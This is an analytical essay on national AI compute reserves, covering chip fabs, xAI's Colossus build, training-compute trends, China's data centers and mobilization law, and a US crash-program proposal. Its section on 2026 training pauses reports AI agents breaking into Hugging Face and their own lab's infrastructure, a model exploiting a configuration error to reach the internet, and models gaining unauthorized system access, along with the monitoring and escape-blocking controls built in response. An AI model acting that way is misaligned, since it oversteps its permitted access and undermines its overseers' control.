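Spare factory capacity is the only one of these reserves that keeps adding output. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping a 2-nanometer fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. If a $30 billion fab makes 25,000 wafers a month and each wafer yields processors for 20 accelerators, a fifth of its capacity would cost $6 billion and could supply processors for 100,000 accelerators a month. The idle reserve of 100,000 accelerators priced earlier would cost $4 billion and would be used up at once. By the end of a 24-month surge, the spare capacity would have added about 1.6 million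 accelerators, if deliveries began after eight months and memory and packaging kept pace.

They would not keep pace without spare plants of their own. Packaging is probably the better place for public money, because TSMC plans to spend only 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items, against 70 to 80 percent on advanced processes. A few spare packaging lines in Arizona would cost much less than a spare fab and would relieve an existing bottleneck. An empty fab building would also be relatively cheap, since equipment accounts for most of a fab's cost. But the owner would have to find that equipment quickly, and TSMC arranges its purchases with toolmakers well in advance.

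Any spare line built during the shortage would attract commercial customers at once, just as a powered site would. The government could let them use it under a standby contract, or it could wait to buy until prices fall. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if the large American technology companies curbed their spending. In a slump like that, SK Hynix would have good reason to sell reserved places cheaply, and a government purchase could preserve lines and trained workers' jobs that the company might otherwise cut.

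## Speeding up and restarting a lab: xAI's Colossus and the 2026 training pauses

A reserve of accelerators is a hedge only if some lab can turn it into a better model before the warning time runs out. The best-known attempt to do this quickly is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 23 months later, in February 2025, the company released Grok 3, its first model that was arguably among the best in the world.

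### Colossus and Grok 3

Musk started by hiring people who already knew how to train large models. Most of xAI's dozen founding members came from Google, its DeepMind lab, OpenAI, Microsoft or the University of Toronto. They could also read the published research on model design and on how performance improves with compute. xAI announced Grok-1 in November 2023, about four months after making its plans public. In xAI's own tests, it beat the model behind the original ChatGPT but trailed GPT-4.

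Next, xAI rented machines. Musk said it trained Grok 2 on 24,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators belonging to Oracle. Grok 2 came out in August 2024 and ranked near the top of a public leaderboard based on users' votes. xAI had therefore done much of its catching up before it had a large data center of its own.

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were running in Memphis and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". That implies a start in early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the site only in June, so it is unclear when he started counting. Either way, xAI was far faster than the roughly 24 months that an American data center typically takes.

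xAI built Colossus in a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. An earlier Data Center Frontier article, *The Colossus Supercomputer*, says that xAI installed the accelerators in 19 days, less than a sixth of the 122-day build. Most of the effort went into preparing the building, its power and its cooling.

Electricity was the tightest constraint. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, did not approve a supply of more than 100 megawatts until November 2024, after Colossus had started up. xAI filled the gap with mobile gas turbines. It ran them for months before the county issued an air permit, and local environmental groups objected. A company trying this now would have more trouble finding turbines, because the largest maker has reportedly sold its output beyond 2030.

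xAI then doubled the site to about 200,000 accelerators in roughly 92 more days. Grok 3 followed on February 17, 2025, five and a half months after Musk's announcement. It led the users' leaderboard at its release, although an OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing a misleading chart of its test scores. From Musk's apparent starting date in May, the whole effort took about nine and a half months. A planner who took 122 days as the surge time would have left out more than half of the wait.

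Nobody had paid to keep any of this ready for xAI. The factory happened to be empty, and the researchers and methods came from years of spending by other companies. A government that wanted to repeat this on demand would have to buy an equivalent of each, or trust that something suitable would be available when needed.

### Meta's rebuilding

Meta is a useful comparison because it already had the chips. In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next model, Llama 4, on more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as xAI had just installed. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. They also complained that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version, not the one it released, to the leaderboard that Grok 3 had topped.

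In response, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, a year after Llama 4 and about ten months after the Scale deal.

A release date is a rough measure, since a company can choose to release a weak model early. But ten months is close to the time xAI needed from the start of Colossus to Grok 3, and in both cases the lab already existed. Meta's experience with Llama 4 also shows that 100,000 accelerators do not guarantee a leading model. A government that stocked accelerators and assumed it could hire a team later might face the same ten-month wait, on top of any delay in power or chips.

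Meta bought expertise by outbidding other American labs, which mostly moved researchers from one American company to another. In a national surge, the same bidding would raise researchers' pay without adding many researchers, unless they came from abroad.

### What a tripling of compute buys

Models improve because companies use more compute and because better methods get more out of each unit of it. Researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get what they call effective compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

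Suppose a lab gets three times the compute it would otherwise have had. The gain, measured in time, is the period in which effective compute would have tripled anyway:

months gained = 12 × ln 3 / ln (5 × 3) ≈ 4.9

A one-time tripling is therefore worth about five months of the ordinary trend. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the trend is faster and the tripling is worth about four months.

The inputs are uncertain. The figure of five for compute is the upper end of an Epoch AI estimate for the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead cites growth in the total stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year. It also collects estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains, which range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training to tenfold for all the methods that go into a finished model. The table gives the value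 of a tripling, in months, across that range.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 3× | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 10× | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The surge therefore puts the lab three to eight months ahead of where it would have been, with most of the plausible combinations falling between four and six. The calculation assumes that extra compute and better methods are interchangeable, that the lab can use all the new machines in one well-connected run, and that the trend continues at the same rate afterward. It leaves out the time the run takes. The lead then stays at about five months unless the lab adds still more compute.

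xAI's record gives a rough check. Musk said that Grok 3 used ten times the compute of Grok 2, which had come out six months earlier. At the 15-fold trend, ten times the compute is worth about ten months. Half a year of better methods, at the average rate, adds another two and a half. By this reckoning xAI made about a year's progress in six months, which fits a company that moved from near the front to the front. The estimate depends on Musk's figure, which nobody outside the company has confirmed.

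A lab might also find the compute by reallocating what it already has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while experiments and other training took the rest. A lab in that position could triple the compute for its final run by raising the share to 30 percent, which would take a bit more than a fifth of the compute from experiments and other training. This would be the cheapest surge available because it needs no new accelerators, but it would cut the work that produces next year's methods.

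### How quickly followers catch up

The faster a follower can match a leader, the longer a government can wait. One measure is how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best models of any kind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed by about three months on average. Its 2024 study had put the lag at about a year, but the two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk that much.

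Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a longer estimate for China in an essay of November 30, 2026. He wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and "rarely more than 6-12 months ..." (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

These lags compare released models. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use can be further ahead than its releases suggest, and Anthropic had several such models in 2026. Followers also learn from leaders' papers and products, and some train their own models on a leader's answers. A rival running a secret crash program would publish nothing, so a follower should expect to take longer to catch up than the recent record implies.

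The size of the reserve a follower needs depends on catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute required to match a level of performance that someone has already reached. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, on one simple measure of performance, the compute needed to match GPT-2, from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. For newer models, which companies also improve after the main training run, estimates are higher and much less settled. Aaron Scher argued in a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year.

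Suppose a leader trains a model on 100,000 accelerators, and a year later a follower tries to match it with a training run of the same length. The follower would need about 33,000 accelerators if catch-up progress is threefold a year, 10,000 if it is tenfold, and fewer than 1,700 if it is 60-fold. A government that expected threefold progress would therefore need a large reserve of accelerators, while one that expected 60-fold progress would barely need a reserve.

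The dispute is partly about data. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the compute used for models since 2024 are uncertain because companies stopped publishing it. There is also disagreement about what to count, since a small model trained on a stronger model's answers looks very efficient only if some of the compute used for the stronger model is left out. High estimates also depend on the follower knowing the current methods, which labs increasingly keep secret. I would not base the size of a reserve on an estimate much above tenfold.

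### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for safety and security reasons. No government or rival forced them to, but because both kept their chips, staff and models, the pauses show how a lab restarts when its capacity is intact. A government holding a reserve would need to know this.

The pauses affected both pretraining, when the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and reinforcement learning (RL), when it later practices on rewarded tasks. RL is riskier to run because the model often has tools and can act on computer systems.

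| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July attack | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Most had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Resumed October 1 |
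| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Planned for January |

OpenAI's first pause followed a cybersecurity evaluation in July during which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that ran software for its training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers first restored a limited, safer way to run code. They then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume, and moved safety research to the new systems first. On August 18, four weeks after the shutdown, a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

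Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause. This was closer to a warm base than to a shutdown, and it probably made the restart easier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large RL run restarted on August 28, a little over five weeks after the July discovery. OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later, but that release did not come from the restarted run, which was for later versions of Astra.

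The new safeguards also reduced how much work the same machines could do. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it monitors. A fixed fleet doing only monitored work would therefore produce about 83 percent as much as before. A government that sized a reserve without counting this overhead would find it too small.

Keeping the hardware idle would have been fairly cheap. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 accelerators, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the illustrative price of $800 million a year for 100,000 accelerators, two idle weeks would cost about $31 million. The lost time mattered more to OpenAI, which said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

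In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training again. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed RL on October 1, ending an 11-day pause, slightly shorter than the two-week one in the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

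Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, the company paused the higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models and built software to block escape attempts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At the end of August, some of those tasks were still paused, awaiting manual review by staff.

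That spring Anthropic had also reassigned staff, beginning in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Reassigned staff are also a kind of reserve, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they might take two or three months to return unless managers are willing to leave the new work unfinished.

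Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the pause still under way in early December 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will not start pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's settings from theft and to improve its behavior, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research runs continue and will make up for part of the delay.

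Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei described. If the 15-fold trend holds, a lab could make up six weeks by getting about 37 percent more compute.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The trend may not hold. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

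This is the basis of the strongest case against holding capacity in reserve. A country that waits falls behind in models, and models do part of the research. When it finally surges, its researchers have weaker AI assistants than the rival's, so the rival is moving faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi draws an alarmed conclusion from METR's report, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

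Catching up takes much more compute when the rival is improving faster. On the 15-fold trend, a lab six months behind could match its rival by using about four times the rival's compute. If the rival's progress ran 1.9 times as fast, the lab would need about 13 times the compute, more than any reserve discussed so far could supply. At that pace, a one-time tripling of compute would make up two and a half months instead of five.

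METR's result has serious limits, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is far more than the measured gain in the models, so either the staff overestimated or other steps in the research are holding progress back.

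In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues asked when this feedback would keep accelerating progress even with no growth in researchers or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

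By this estimate, the feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate without limit. If the strengths in the model stayed constant and researchers and compute kept growing steadily, feedback of 60 percent would still eventually make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be with no feedback, and progress would then hold at that speed. Lost time would cost more to recover, but a rich enough follower could still recover it with a surge of compute.

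The paper reports that the return has been rising and that its model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. It also gives reasons why this might not happen. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, which power and capital may limit, and AI may improve at tasks that are easy to check without improving at the rest. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind that judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He summarized METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

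The feedback also changes what belongs in a reserve. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices it charges customers. Agents run on inference, so scattered accelerators that could not train a new model could still help a lab's researchers design one. But they would be of little use for this without access to a current frontier model, so a reserve that ran last year's models would start at a disadvantage.

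Anthropic has begun to slow the feedback deliberately. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. A 14-day wait would have kept each model out of research for about a third of the time before the next was ready, and a 60-day wait would have kept it out for that entire time. Anthropic adopted the wait voluntarily, and no American or Chinese rival has to do the same.

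## China's spare power, idle data centers and mobilization system

The warning time the United States would get depends partly on how fast China could finish a crash program. China has more than twice as much electricity as the United States, builds data centers quickly, and has a law that lets the government requisition private equipment. But it is short of advanced accelerators, and most of its best ones already have paying users.

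### Electricity and construction

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts this at more than double American consumption. The increase of about 490 TWh equals 11 percent of US generation in 2022, based on figures in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026) reports that all of China's computing centers together used 170 TWh in 2025, about a third of that increase.

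China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity and 119 gigawatts of wind in 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). These capacity figures overstate the power a data center could draw. In Inner Mongolia, a 360-megawatt wind and solar project with its own line to a computing cluster delivers a little more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. That averages about 80 megawatts. The capacity of thermal plants, which can run at night, grew by 6 percent to just over 1,500 gigawatts (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026)), an increase of about 85 gigawatts.

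A grid's reserve margin is the dependable capacity it has left over at peak demand. Average plant output gives a rough idea of that margin. China's thermal plants produced 581 TWh in December 2025, according to Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026), which works out to an average of about 780 gigawatts, or 52 percent of capacity. Some of the remaining capacity is not spare, because plants need repairs and peak demand is well above average. The industry's forecast for 2026, in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), was that supply and demand would be balanced overall but tight in some regions in summer. Still, a 5-gigawatt training site would have needed less than 1 percent of the average unused thermal capacity in December 2025.

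China also builds data centers faster than the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) reports that Chinese companies routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, about half the typical American time estimated by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The two figures may not be measured from the same starting point, since the American one runs from project approval to working chips. Everlyn and colleagues attribute China's speed to prefabricated modules and to a lack of power constraints, labor shortages and public protests.

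### Empty buildings and a shortage of computing

In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build data centers in western regions, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Local governments competed for the projects. A Reuters investigation, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in these centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Officials and investors had expected state bodies to buy the computing and often built without checking demand. Four of Reuters' sources put utilization at 20 to 30 percent, and more than 100 projects were canceled in 18 months.

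Some evidence of a glut has little to do with AI. A 2024 report by a government research center, cited in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), found that private owners used less than 5 percent of their servers' central processors. These general-purpose chips are unsuitable for training a frontier model.

By 2026, China was short of advanced computing while lower- and mid-tier machines sat unused, according to *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026). Zheng Zheng, who manages a Shanghai network company, said at a November conference that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). He said this is because training needs large clusters while inference needs small ones, machines are overbooked at peak hours and idle at others, and the places with cheap power have few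 customers.

Rental prices support this account. *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), from the Chinese price-reporting company SMM, records that the lowest rent for a server with eight Nvidia A100s had risen 8.6 percent, to 38,000 yuan a month. If customers are bidding up the rent on a chip released in 2020, the idle machines are probably not Nvidia accelerators in convenient places. Chinese firms are also short of data center space outside the mainland. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (2026) reports that wholesale prices for data center space in Hong Kong rose 90 percent in 2026 and that Chinese companies took almost all of the space.

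### The national computing network

To address the mismatch, Beijing is trying to connect the data centers and sell their unused capacity through a common platform. In 2025 officials were planning a state-run cloud service with the three state telecoms companies and aimed to connect public computing nationwide by 2028. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), also began screening new projects and barred local governments from taking part in small ones.

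By the end of 2025 a national platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The platform could schedule work on 110,000 petaflops (PFLOPS) of capacity, about 7 percent of the country's 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 performs about one petaflop at the precision normally used for AI, so if the official count uses that measure, the platform could schedule work on the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s. xAI first installed about that many in Memphis, but the Chinese capacity is spread over many sites and several kinds of chip.

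China's AI computing had grown to 2,185 exaflops (2.185 million PFLOPS) by June 2026, and the government wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The industry ministry also announced that it could monitor computing nationwide. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes a service platform that is connecting 31 provincial-level regions and has more than 10,000 business customers.

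In a surge, monitoring computing capacity may be more useful than scheduling it. Chinese officials apparently have a running inventory, whereas President Biden's revoked reporting order would have given the US government only a partial one. Chinese officials would still have to get the machines in their inventory to work together.

### Training on old and mixed chips

A large training run is hard to spread over distant sites, as the earlier example of two linked data centers showed. Mixing different chips also slows a run, even within one building, because all the machines must finish each step before the next begins.

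Suppose a cluster has 9,000 new accelerators and 1,000 old ones that are a fifth as fast. If every chip gets the same share of the work, each step takes as long as the old chips need, and the cluster performs like 2,000 new ones. It would run faster with the old chips unplugged. If each old chip gets a fifth of a normal share, the cluster performs like 9,200 new ones, which is about 2 percent better than the new chips alone but takes a good deal of extra engineering.

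Chips from different makers are even harder to combine. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* points out that Nvidia accelerators use CUDA software while Huawei's use CANN. Developers would have to make the same program run correctly on both and give matching results. Chen Yili, of a think tank under the industry ministry, told a conference in 2025 that users of the national cloud would not need to know which chips they were using. That is realistic for a company running a finished model, but much less so for a lab training a new one across tens of thousands of accelerators.

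Old chips are more useful for inference than for training. If each ran at a fifth of the speed of a new chip, 100,000 old chips could take over serving users from 20,000 new ones, provided they have enough memory for the model. The lab could then use the new chips for training.

Distance would not necessarily rule out the western sites for training. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a critical article from an Australian policy institute, attributes many of the empty buildings to slow connections but notes that training generally doesn't happen in real time. A remote site could therefore train a model if all the accelerators were there.

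China had 42 clusters of about 10,000 accelerators each by the end of 2025, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 accelerators to train GPT-6 Astra. Chinese companies are trying to build at that scale, but a new site of that size takes planning even in China. SMM's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers* reports that a cluster in eastern China had been delayed to the fourth quarter of 2026 and that suppliers could not easily shorten the lead times for racks and power equipment at the same time.

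### Mobilization law and the offices that would apply it

Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the legislature's standing committee can order a national or regional mobilization when something threatens China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. If a direct threat requires immediate action, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time, according to Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010). China revised the law in 2026, so some details may have changed.

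China's defense mobilization law requires citizens and organizations to accept the requisition of civilian resources once a mobilization begins, as quoted in SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. The National Defense Law, revised in 2020, also lets the state take equipment, facilities and premises for mobilization (China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020)). That wording would plausibly cover a data center and its accelerators. The US president had an equivalent power but lost it in 1953.

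The offices that would carry this out are newer. Chang (2024), in *National Defense Mobilization*, confirms that provincial and city governments set up mobilization offices at the end of 2022, building on their civil air defense offices. The new offices took over paperwork from the army's provincial commands and are now subject to the NDRC, which also screens data center projects. The Diplomat (2024) also reports offices at the grassroots level.

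They inherited a weak system. Chang describes local bodies with too few staff, some of them part-time, and officials who neglected defense projects because their promotions depended on economic growth. The national commission above them had six working offices for tasks such as transport, air defense and the economy, but none for computing. The system also includes surveys of what can be mobilized, and Recorded Future's *Inside China's National Defense Mobilization Reform* (2022) examined a draft military document on them. Chang expects the reforms to improve the system but considers them unfinished.

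China also has a reserve of people. According to congressional testimony by Thorne (2024), "new-type" militia units recruit specialists from private companies, including in AI. But militia training has long been poor, partly because military duties conflict with members' jobs.

Beijing may not need the mobilization law. State telecoms companies own about a third of the country's data center capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. The government can also withhold permission for new projects or subsidize those it favors. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity and rents nearly all of it, so even the largest private user depends on landlords that the state can influence.

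Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to lease almost 4 gigawatts of data centers abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026, and say the companies also rent hundreds of thousands of accelerators from Western cloud providers. China could not requisition any of this computing, and Washington could try to cut it off just when a race began.

### The shortage of advanced chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China. These restrictions are the most critical cost burden on Chinese AI, according to an analysis reported in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026). Everlyn and colleagues agree that the controls limit supply but stress that Chinese companies are still filling AI data centers remarkably quickly. They count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the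 United States at the end of 2026. The gap in AI hardware is probably much wider, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025.

Chinese companies disclose little about how many accelerators they make, but rental prices give some idea of how much customers value the chips. The figures below come from SMM's reports of September and October 2026.

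| Server | Monthly rent (yuan) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 132,000 | Five years |
| Nvidia H100 | 87,000 | One year minimum |
| Nvidia H20, made for the Chinese market | 54,500 | Not stated |
| Nvidia A100 | 39,000 | Average |
| Huawei Ascend 910B2 | 20,000 | Three years, one customer's budget |

These are mostly asking prices in different regions and on different terms, so small differences mean nothing. But the Huawei server's rent is much lower than the others, at about half the A100's and 15 percent of the H200's. In November 2025 China began subsidizing up to half the electricity cost of data centers that use domestic chips, according to The Strategist. Cheap power can offset the running costs of inefficient chips, but it cannot increase their supply.

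Memory is another limit. In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce. New Chinese accelerators would largely depend on memory that China had stockpiled or could make itself.

### A hidden reserve or stranded assets

American analysts have often treated China's power and central direction as a decisive advantage. A January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project rates the American AI industry ahead in technical performance but calls China's "more organized to pursue AGI". On this view, China's empty data centers are the prepared sites that American planners want.

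The Strategist argues the opposite. It describes debts in Guizhou, a province presented as a model for the program, and a rebuke from President Xi Jinping, who asked whether every province needed an AI and computing industry. It concludes that many data centers risk becoming stranded assets. Everlyn and colleagues reject both views, calling "China is big" and "China is empty" lazy assumptions. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell the data that would replace those assumptions.

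Overbuilding has left China with many empty buildings that have working power connections, which are bad investments but would be a useful reserve in a surge. The best use of the idle centers might be to move their chips to one site, which is easier than linking sites. xAI installed 100,000 accelerators in 19 days once its building was ready. If the state moved the chips from ten of the 42 clusters to one powered site, it would have about 100,000 accelerators there, although they would be of several types and need new network equipment.

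Most of the machines worth moving are already in use, however, so the government would have to take them from the companies that serve China's AI users. China can therefore surge, but mainly by reallocating machines quickly. It could probably put together one very large training run within months. If one such run were enough, this would shorten the time a Chinese crash program needs (R in the timing condition). If success took several years of growing compute, chip supply would slow China down even with ample power and buildings.

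### What outsiders could see

A formal mobilization order would be the clearest sign, but the state could start a crash program without one. Other signs are more ambiguous.

| Sign | What it could mean | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers vanish from the rental market | The state or a national program has taken them | Commercial demand |
| Chinese firms suddenly rent much more computing abroad | Their machines at home have been reassigned | Overseas expansion, already under way |
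| One site starts drawing several gigawatts | A new training cluster | A commercial campus |
| Leading labs stop releasing open models | Secrecy | A change of business strategy |
| More militia units in technology companies | Preparation for war | Domestic security |

The last sign is the least useful for AI, because a crisis over Taiwan would produce it even without an AI program. Recorded Future's *China's Militia Forces Train to "Get Strong" in the New Era* recommends watching the militia as an indicator of Beijing's intentions. The Diplomat connects the new company units to war preparation around Taiwan, while the Jamestown Foundation's *China's People's Armed Forces Departments* attributes their growth to worries about domestic security.

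A 5-gigawatt site running all year would use about 44 TWh, a quarter of what all Chinese computing centers used in 2025. Satellites could spot such a site during construction, but China already builds so many large data centers that one more would prove little.

Users might notice a program that instead converted existing inference centers. By early August 2026, Chinese models had been the most used for 15 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers, mostly outside China, access to many companies' models. If a Chinese lab diverted accelerators from serving customers to training a larger model, foreign developers might see slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices within days. Heavy demand can cause the same symptoms, but it would be a much weaker explanation if several Chinese companies cut service at once while rental listings disappeared.

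## A crash program now or capacity in reserve: the 2024 commission proposal and RAND's exercise

A foreign government might learn of a Chinese crash program only from rental listings disappearing and chatbots slowing down. A president who distrusted such clues could start an American crash program first. In November 2024, a congressional advisory body recommended doing so.

### The commission's proposal

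All 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the ten recommendations they considered most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The funding matters as much as the authority, since Congress later authorized eight multiyear munitions purchases without funding them. The list also recommends a DX rating, the highest military priority, for AI.

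The commission set no budget or deadline and left the details to the executive branch. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who brought the idea to his colleagues, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that companies would do the work under contract, as they had in the atomic and Apollo programs.

Kuiken also argued against waiting, because he thought the United States should assume that China's progress will surprise it and should not rely on intelligence agencies to report it in time. In the timing condition, this means assuming that d, the time needed to detect a rival's program, may be long. If detection takes as long as the program itself, the warning time is zero, and a reserve helps only if the government can tolerate being behind for as long as it takes to decide and surge.

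The commission was more willing to invest in early warning of war. It asked for a classified assessment, within 180 days, of how well intelligence agencies could track signs that China was preparing for imminent conflict. The signs it listed included energy stockpiles and factories switching to military goods, but not AI computing.

The government could also use the commission's two tools as a hedge. It could sign multiyear contracts for options on computing instead of firm orders, and apply the DX rating only after a trigger event.

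### The evidence about China

Kuiken's argument works even if China is not yet racing. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found that the commission's long report mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending an American program, and concluded that the report offered no evidence for Helberg's claim.

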